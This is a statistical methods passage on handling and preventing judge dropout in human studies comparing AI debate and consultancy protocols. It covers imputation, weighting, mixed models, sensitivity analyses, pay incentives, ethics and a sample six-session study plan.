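Seaman, White and colleagues (2012), in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, note that imputation usually makes better use of the data than weighting but is more complicated. Imputation needs a model of the missing values, while weighting needs only a model of who has complete data. "Doubly robust" methods use both kinds of model and are generally valid if either is correct. Seaman and colleagues also describe combining the two approaches by imputing isolated gaps and using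 weights for large missing blocks. In an oversight study, researchers could impute skipped questions and use weights to account for judges who missed whole sessions.

### Models with an effect for each judge

A mixed-effects model uses every verdict a judge gave, including those from judges who later left, and does not need to fill in the rest. A typical version for an oversight study is

log-odds of a correct verdict = a + b × debate + c × session + d × debate × session + judge + question

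"Debate" is 1 in the debate arm and 0 in the consultancy arm. The judge term allows accuracy to vary between judges, and the question term allows difficulty to vary between questions. If sessions are numbered from zero, b is debate's advantage in the first session, and d shows whether judges learn faster under debate. The misinformation experiment used a similar model, with terms for participants and claims, to test whether the briefings helped more with unfamiliar claims.

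The model pulls each judge's estimated skill towards the group average, especially when the judge has given few verdicts. Suppose judges' true accuracy averages 70%, with a standard deviation of ten points. A judge who gets five of ten questions right and then leaves would have an estimated accuracy of about 63%. A judge who gets 30 of 60 right would have an estimate of about 55%, because bad luck is less likely to explain a low score over 60 questions.

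In the six-session cohort, the model would remove most of the false learning curve because it can attribute the rising average to the stronger judges who remain. Some error would be left because dropout depends on the judges' true skill, which ten verdicts measure poorly, so the results are not quite missing at random. Longer sessions reduce this error.

The model can still overestimate learning, as a completers-only curve can, if stronger judges learn faster and stay longer. Researchers can give each judge a separate slope, but estimating it requires several sessions per judge. If judges typically leave just as their accuracy collapses, even a model with separate slopes will overestimate how accurate they would have been had they stayed.

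### Carrying the last score forward

A much simpler method reuses a missing judge's last score for every later session. This assumes that the judge would not have improved or got worse, and that their last score was not unusually lucky or unlucky. White says the assumption is rarely justified.

Suppose every judge in the six-session cohort improves by one point per session. The true average in session six is 75%, but carrying leavers' last scores forward gives 72.8% because it leaves out the improvement they would have made after leaving. An arm that kept all its judges would show 75%, so its protocol would seem 2.2 points better even if the two were equally good. This error would occur even if judges left at random.

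*Missing Data Approaches in eHealth Research* explains that the direction of the error depends on what would have happened without dropout. The method underestimates the benefit of a treatment that leads to steady improvement, but it can favour a treatment for a declining condition because it keeps the good early scores of people who leave. If judges tire over many sessions, the same error would make the arm that lost them earliest look best.

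Carrying scores forward can also bias the result when judges leave after an unlucky score. In the earlier example, where equally skilled judges leave after an unlucky first session, carrying their scores into session two gives an overall average of 66.4%, while averaging only the judges who returned gives the correct 70%.

*Allowing for uncertainty due to missing and LOCF imputed outcomes in meta‐analysis* notes that researchers commonly use last observation carried forward (LOCF) in mental health trials, where dropout may exceed 50%. That doesn't justify using it for judges, who are often studied to see whether they improve.

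### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

Weighting, imputation and mixed models all depend on an assumption about the missing scores that researchers cannot check. A tipping-point analysis measures how badly that assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Researchers first estimate the missing scores as if they were missing at random. They then lower these estimates by an amount called δ (delta), repeat the analysis with increasing values of δ, and note the value at which the conclusion changes.

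Suppose debate leads consultancy by ten points after imputation, with 20% of debate scores and 40% of consultancy scores missing. Lowering the imputed debate scores by δ reduces debate's average by 0.2 × δ. With a standard error of 2.8 points, the lead must be at least about 5.5 points to be statistically significant. It falls below that if the missing debate judges would have scored about 23 points below their predicted accuracy, and it disappears if they would have scored 50 points below. A further drop of 23 points would be surprising because the predictions already allow for the leavers' poor earlier scores.

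This calculation does not adjust the consultancy judges' scores. The missing judges in that arm might have done better than predicted, for example because the best ones left for other work. The next table adjusts the scores in both arms.

| Missing debate judges compared with prediction | Consultancy leavers 10 points better | Consultancy leavers as predicted | Consultancy leavers 10 points worse |
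|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 points worse | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 points worse | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Each entry is debate's lead in percentage points. The lead is no longer statistically significant if participants who left the debate arm did ten points worse than predicted and those who left the consultancy arm did ten points better. Errors of that size in both arms are easier to imagine than a 23-point error in one. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes trials that used such two-way analyses.

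Adjusting the imputed scores in both arms by the same amount can make a result look more robust than it is. *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"* added the same constant to the imputed scores in both arms. When equal shares of the two arms are missing, this shifts both averages equally and leaves the difference unchanged, however large the constant is. In the debate example, lowering the imputed scores in both arms would increase debate's lead, because consultancy has more missing scores.

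Researchers still have to judge whether the tipping point is plausible. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, which concerns health questionnaires, recommends comparing it with the smallest difference that matters on the scale in use instead of applying a fixed threshold. In studies of judges, researchers can also compare it with the difference in practice accuracy between judges who left and those who stayed.

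### What 20 judges allow, and what 200 allow

Suppose 20% of judges drop out of debate and 40% drop out of consultancy, and the remaining judges average 80% accuracy in debate and 70% in consultancy. Each judge answers 60 questions, and true accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points across judges. The table gives approximate ranges for debate's lead in a study with 20 judges and in one with 200.

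| | 20 judges | 200 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who finish, debate and consultancy | 8 and 6 | 80 and 60 |
| 95% interval, ignoring dropout | −4 to +24 | +6 to +14 |
| Worst-case bounds, ignoring chance | −18 to +42 | −18 to +42 |
| Lee bounds, ignoring chance | +5 to +15 | +5 to +15 |
| 95% interval for Lee bounds | −7 to +27 | +1 to +19 |

A larger study reduces the uncertainty from chance but not the uncertainty from dropout. With 20 judges, a true ten-point lead would have only about a 45% chance of reaching statistical significance, even if nobody dropped out.

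The usual intervals for Lee bounds also rely on large samples. Chang and Yu (2026), in *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect*, developed a test that remains valid in small samples. It tests the hypothesis that the treatment affects none of the people who would stay in the study whichever arm they were assigned to, and it still assumes monotonicity. The researcher lists every set of such people that fits the data, calculates a p-value for each set by reshuffling the assignment to arms, and keeps the largest p-value. With eight debate judges remaining, there are only 256 possible sets, so a computer could check them all.

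The test is conservative: in Chang and Yu's simulation with 100 participants, 90% of whom would stay in the study whichever arm they were in, it found a false effect in 0.2% of cases, although the threshold allowed 5%. It detected a true effect of one standard deviation 92% of the time, but its power would be much lower with 20 judges.

With 20 judges and perhaps nearly a thousand verdicts, researchers can fit a simple mixed-effects model, but they have too few judges to estimate reliably how much judges differ. Six leavers are also too few for a useful model of who stays, since a common rule of thumb is to have about ten leavers for each characteristic in the model. Researchers can instead show every judge's scores by session, report the worst-case bounds, and work out what scores from the six missing judges would have changed the result. They should also report the result with absent verdicts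 counted as coin flips, if that is the estimand they chose.

With 200 judges and 60 leavers, researchers can use a mixed-effects model or multiple imputation for the main estimate, provided they have a practice score and results from each session. As a check, they could fit a weighting model with perhaps six characteristics. Lee bounds and a two-way tipping-point analysis would show how much the conclusion depends on the missing judges. With losses this uneven, the interval for the Lee bounds only just excludes zero, running from a lead of one point to a lead of 19.

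## How can a study keep its judges and plan for losses?

Recruiting extra judges is the simplest protection against dropout, but it only restores the sample size. To reduce bias, researchers have to keep more of the judges they assign, or design the study so that people who are likely to quit do so before random assignment.

### How many judges to recruit

If 10% of recruits never start, and 5% of the remaining judges leave before each of five later sessions, 69.6% will finish (0.90 × 0.95⁵). To expect 106 judges to finish, the number Recchia and colleagues planned for, researchers would need 153 recruits, but they would still fall short a little over 40% of the time. They would need about 163 recruits for a 90% chance of finishing with at least 106 judges, and more if one event, such as an exam week, could remove many judges at once.

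The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a five-day study on Prolific in which people asked an AI system for advice about relationships. Of the 1,381 people who took a paid intake survey, the researchers excluded 82, and another 152 never started. Of the 1,107 who finished the first session, 999 (90%) finished all five. But *Methodological considerations for behavioral studies relying on response time outcomes* reports that online studies can lose more than 75% of participants within a week, mostly between screening and the first session. At a 75% loss, a study would need 424 recruits to finish with 106.

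A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the completion rate. If 14 of 20 pilot judges finish, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, so the study might need between 120 and 230 recruits. Recruiting in waves is safer, because researchers can adjust the size of later waves to the losses in the first.

Judges who stay but ignore the protocol cost more statistical power than judges who leave. The number of judges a study needs is proportional to

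(σ / effect)²

where σ is the standard deviation of judges' scores. If a share d of judges ignore the protocol and gain nothing from it, the average effect shrinks to (1 − d) times its full size. The study then needs 1/(1 − d)² times as many judges. With one judge in five ignoring debate, that is 1/0.64, or 1.56 times as many, so 106 becomes 166. If one judge in five left and the researchers analysed only those who stayed, they would need 1.25 times as many, or 133.

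Recruiting extra judges restores statistical power but does not reduce selection bias. Suppose judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points, and selective retention makes the completers' average 1.4 points too high. If each completer answers 60 questions, the standard error is about 1.1 points with 106 completers and about 0.35 with 1,060, but the average is 1.4 points too high in both cases.

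### How much difference pay makes

Higher hourly pay can reduce dropout, at least when pay starts low. In *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) randomly assigned 225 people on Prolific to advertised pay of $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for a two-part study lasting about half an hour. Dropout was 40% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one. However, 65 of the 73 dropouts left during part one, which required installing software, so the experiment provides little evidence about getting people to return. In the earlier experiment with five sessions on Prolific, paying £9 an hour instead of £6 made no significant difference to dropout.

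Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, tested rising payments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. They paid 359 people $0.50, $1 or $2 for a half-hour survey and told them in advance what they would earn for returning weeks later, which was the same amount, twice as much or four times as much. The return rates for these three offers were 33%, 35% and 58%.

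The size of the next payment seems to have mattered more than the starting pay. When the second survey paid $2, 50% of those who had started on $0.50 came back, compared with 45% of those who had started on $2. Each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers advertised each rate separately, so different rates may have attracted different people. All but one of the groups earned less than $6 an hour, far below what the judges in most oversight studies would accept.

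The form of payment has made less difference than the amount:

- Villanti, Vallencourt and colleagues (2020), in *Recruiting and Retaining Youth and Young Adults*, randomly assigned 1,517 young people to a guaranteed $10 per survey, a weekly draw for $50, or their choice of the two. About 72% completed the six-month survey, with no difference between groups. Everyone was also promised a bonus for completing all three surveys, so the trial can't show whether the bonus itself helped.
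- Businelle, Hébert and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment*, compared $1 per survey with payments that depended on the share completed over 28 days. Participants completed 83.9% and 83.0% of the surveys, which was not a significant difference.
- *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* found no improvement in the week after an unannounced bonus. Students who won a prize draw completed fewer surveys the following week.

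Research on crowd work gives some support for completion bonuses. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes an experiment by Difallah and colleagues in which a bonus for reaching a milestone was the best way to keep workers until that point. The workers did their tasks in one uninterrupted series, though, so the bonus might work less well with a week between sessions.

Evidence from medical trials is also weak. Cochrane's *Strategies that might help to encourage people to continue to participate* reviewed 81 studies of retention involving more than 100,000 people, and none of its 52 comparisons had high-certainty evidence. Money combined with a reminder or advance notice had moderate support. Most of these studies tried to get people to return a postal questionnaire, which takes much less effort than reading arguments for hours.

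### Whom each payment keeps

The next table compares four ways of paying an average of $240 for six sessions of ten questions.

| Payment | Earned by a judge who leaves after session three | Earned for doing session six |
|---|---|---|
| $40 a session | $120 | $40 |
| $30 a session and $60 for finishing | $90 | $90 |
| Rising from $30 to $50 in steps of $4 | $102 | $50 |
| $26 a session and $2 per correct verdict | $114 if right 60% of the time, $126 if right 80% | $38 or $42 |

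If all sessions take two hours, the first option pays $20 an hour. Paying for actual time also protects careful, slow judges. A large completion bonus gives everyone a reason to reach the end, including bored judges who may click through the last sessions without reading. Rising payments have the same effect, but weaker. In Auer and colleagues' study, people who returned and people who dropped out had done about equally well on the first survey's attention checks, so there was no sign that the payments mainly kept careful or careless people.

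Accuracy bonuses are more likely to create selective retention because they pay strong judges more to stay. *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting* (Dohmen and Falk, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose between fixed pay and pay that depended on results. Output was higher under variable pay, largely because more productive people chose it. An earlier version of the paper, *Performance Pay and Multi-Dimensional Sorting*, also reports that people who disliked risk preferred fixed pay. These people were choosing a contract, but a judge deciding whether to return faces a similar choice.

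An accuracy bonus can also make dropout unequal between arms. If judges are right 84% of the time under debate and 74% under consultancy, a bonus of $2 per correct verdict pays debate judges an average of $2 more per ten-verdict session. The better protocol would then keep more of its judges partly because it paid more.

The bonus can affect accuracy itself. In a proofreading task, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) found that each extra dollar of bonus led workers to catch 1.4 more errors on average, though the gain shrank as the bonus grew. Accuracy measured with a large bonus may therefore not apply to staff on a fixed wage. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) paid its human judges $4.50 plus a small bonus of $0.50 for a correct verdict. Researchers should also avoid visible accuracy targets, since many crowd workers in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*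 quit after falling below one.

### Judges must be free to leave

Withholding pay until the end may improve retention, but it penalises people for withdrawing. Ritchey and colleagues told participants that they would not be paid until they had completed part two. Auer and colleagues told participants that skipping the second survey would not affect their pay for the first. The second approach is fairer to judges, who may have worked for many hours before stopping.

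*Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants* (Mongelli, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ethical objections to paying people in medical trials. Payment may undermine free consent, lead people to take unreasonable risks, and place the burdens of research mostly on people with low incomes. Judging arguments is much safer than taking an experimental drug, so high pay is less of a concern here. But low pay can be unfair. Auer and colleagues argue that online workers are vulnerable to exploitation because they have little power to negotiate.

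Researchers may not need to withhold money to keep judges in a study. *Recruitment and retention of adolescents* cites evidence that unconditional payments made before participation retain at least as many people as payments made afterwards. Researchers could reasonably pay judges for each session soon after it ends, whether or not they return, and keep any completion bonus small compared with that pay.

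A judge who stops using the protocol may still be willing to answer a few questions, so consent forms should separate stopping the task from refusing further contact. Some people may also want their data deleted, an option Akbulut and colleagues offered to everyone after the study, including people who had finished only part of it. Researchers have to honour these requests, but they can still report the number in each arm.

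### Putting the tedious part first

Horton and colleagues recommend a "hook" phase, a tedious but well-paid task that everyone does before random assignment. Participants lose the fee for this task if they don't finish the experiment. People with little patience tend to quit during the hook, and those who continue have a financial reason to stay. The researchers say they could consistently reduce attrition to zero this way, but they give no figures. They say the method is ethical only if participants know from the start roughly what they will do, how long it will take and the minimum they will earn.

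Oversight studies can use the method without the forfeited fee. Judges have to read instructions and practise anyway, and researchers can put both before random assignment. A hook doesn't guarantee equal dropout across arms, though. When Joe and Leif added a tedious counting task, total dropout fell sharply, but the rates still differed between arms.

A longer trial period works the same way. Akbulut and colleagues presented their intake survey as an eligibility check and paid everyone $20 an hour for it, whether or not they were invited back. Losses during a trial period, like other losses before random assignment, narrow the population that the results describe. If fewer weak applicants than strong ones pass, the study will also understate the average benefit of a protocol that mainly helps weaker judges. Researchers should therefore report how many people began the trial period and compare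 the practice scores of those who passed with those of everyone else.

Zhou and Fishbach tested a much cheaper remedy in their fourth study. Before the task, they warned people what it involved, asked for their Mechanical Turk ID and explained how dropout damages research. According to Collins, participants also had to write out "I will answer open-ended questions." Ritchey and colleagues report that these steps reduced dropout in a five-minute survey from about 50% to about 20%. Zhou and Fishbach call the approach a "partial remedy".

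Ritchey and colleagues tried similar instructions in their own experiment, where participants had to type "I will complete the entire task." At the lower pay rate, dropout was 36% with the extra instructions and 44% without them. At the higher rate, it was about 23% either way. Neither difference was significant, but the groups were small, and the results at the lower rate are compatible with anything from a modest decrease in the odds of finishing to a near-tripling. Warning people about the workload is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and lets them make an informed choice.

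### Arranging the sessions

Debate and consultancy should demand similar amounts of work of judges. If two debaters each write 300 words per round and a consultant writes 300, debate judges have twice as much to read. Researchers could let the consultant write 600 words, or give consultancy judges more rounds. This reduces one cause of unequal dropout but changes the protocol. If real consultancies would be short, a study that lengthens them will not show how well they work in practice.

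Researchers should record judges' skill and background in the first session, before anyone learns which arm they are in. Ritchey and colleagues put their background questions in part two, and about a third of participants left before answering them. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, missing demographic details for participants who dropped out also ruled out tighter Lee bounds.

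If every judge uses both protocols, researchers should have judges switch between them early. Suppose judges spend three sessions on one protocol and then three on the other, and 5% leave before each session after the first. Only 86% would reach the second protocol. If each session instead has five debates and five consultancies in random order, everyone who finishes the first session provides a comparison. The disadvantage is that researchers can't tell which protocol made a judge leave, or measure how judges learn under one protocol alone.

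Reminders are also cheap. *How do trial teams plan for retention during the design stage* found that they were the most common retention strategy in medical trials, but that most evidence for them was of low or very low certainty. Akbulut and colleagues sent three reminders for each session and excluded anyone who missed the deadline, which was 22 hours after the session opened. A study would lose fewer judges if it let those who miss a deadline rejoin at the next session.

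### Following up a sample of leavers

Researchers can learn a lot by persuading a few of the judges who left to return. Lo and colleagues describe double sampling, in which researchers randomly select some of the people who left and make a special effort to get their results. The selection has to be random because the people who are easiest to persuade are probably the most like the judges who stayed.

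Suppose 70 of 100 judges in an arm finish and average 76% in the last session. The researchers randomly choose ten of the 30 leavers and offer them double pay to complete that session. If all ten do so and average 66%, the estimate for the whole arm is

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 66% = 73.0%

This method needs no assumption about why people left. If only eight of the ten return, the other two represent 6% of the arm. Ignoring chance, worst-case bounds would be six points wide, compared with 30 points without follow-up.

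The estimate describes how accurate the arm's judges would be if they all judged the last session, including those who needed double pay to do so. It does not describe what happens when an organisation lets those people leave. Researchers shouldn't advertise the higher payment in advance, since some judges might leave to get it, but they can say at the start that they may contact people who stop and that anyone may refuse.

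### A plan for six sessions and two protocols

This plan compares debate with consultancy in separate arms, so that researchers can see how many judges drop out under each protocol. It has 163 recruits and uses the loss rates from the start of this section. Session one consists of the hook and the skill test. Researchers randomly assign each judge to an arm only when that judge opens session two, so anyone who leaves earlier can't be reacting to a protocol.

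| Session | Expected judges | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | Instructions and 20 short practice questions, under the same protocol for everyone |
| 2 | 139 | Random assignment, then ten questions under debate or consultancy |
| 3 | 132 | Ten questions |
| 4 | 126 | Ten questions |
| 5 | 119 | Ten questions |
| 6 | 114 | Ten questions |

About 19% of the assigned judges would leave before the end, compared with 30% if the researchers had assigned all 163 recruits at enrolment. To keep the arms similar in skill, the researchers could set a fixed practice score and assign judges above and below it separately.

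The researchers pay judges $40 within two days of each session, which takes about two hours, and another $30 for finishing session six. They also pay 25 cents for each correct verdict from session two onwards, so over the whole study a judge who is right 80% of the time earns only $2.50 more than one who is right 60% of the time. They pay these accuracy bonuses at the end of the study, including to judges who left early. The expected cost is about $37,000 before platform fees, including double pay for the judges they follow up after dropout.

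Judges have six days to complete each session and receive three reminders. The researchers can replace no-shows freely because no-shows have not yet been assigned to an arm. A judge who opens session two, sees the protocol and closes the browser counts as assigned, with no verdicts. A judge who misses one session stays in the study.

**Replacements.** The researchers do not replace anyone after assignment. They turn off any setting that automatically refills places, because in Ritchey and colleagues' study Prolific offered each vacated place in a group to a new participant. If fewer than 106 judges seem likely to finish, the researchers recruit another wave under the same terms and randomly assign its members to the two arms. They decide this from attendance, without looking at accuracy.

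After session six, the researchers randomly choose half of the judges who dropped out of each arm and offer them $80 to complete that session under their original protocol. This follow-up sample would be six or seven people per arm. Because dropouts make up less than a fifth of each arm, the small sample would add only about 1.3 points of standard error to the arm's final average.

The researchers register the main analysis before session two. The main result is the difference in accuracy between arms, adjusted for practice score. It includes all judges assigned to each arm and counts missing verdicts as 50%. Costello and colleagues used a similar rule in their study of conspiracy beliefs, assuming that people who left had not changed their minds. Judges who can't answer the questions alone start at about 50%, so the two rules are nearly equivalent for them.

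With these losses, about 10% of verdicts would be missing, and a true ten-point lead for debate would shrink to about nine points. If one judge in five also ignored the debates, the lead would shrink to about seven. The study would have roughly a 90% chance of detecting a seven-point difference, assuming judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of ten points.

The researchers exclude people only for reasons recorded in session one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* excluded 31 of 400 people for reading too fast or failing a story check that came after the verdict. Similar rules could unbalance this study's two arms.

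**Secondary analyses.** The researchers also report retention and completers' accuracy in each arm, a mixed-effects model, Lee bounds, a two-way tipping-point analysis and the estimate that includes the dropouts they followed up. They decide in advance what to conclude if these disagree. For example, if debate comes out ahead only when missing verdicts are scored as coin flips, they would conclude that it keeps more judges but would not claim that it helps people judge more accurately.
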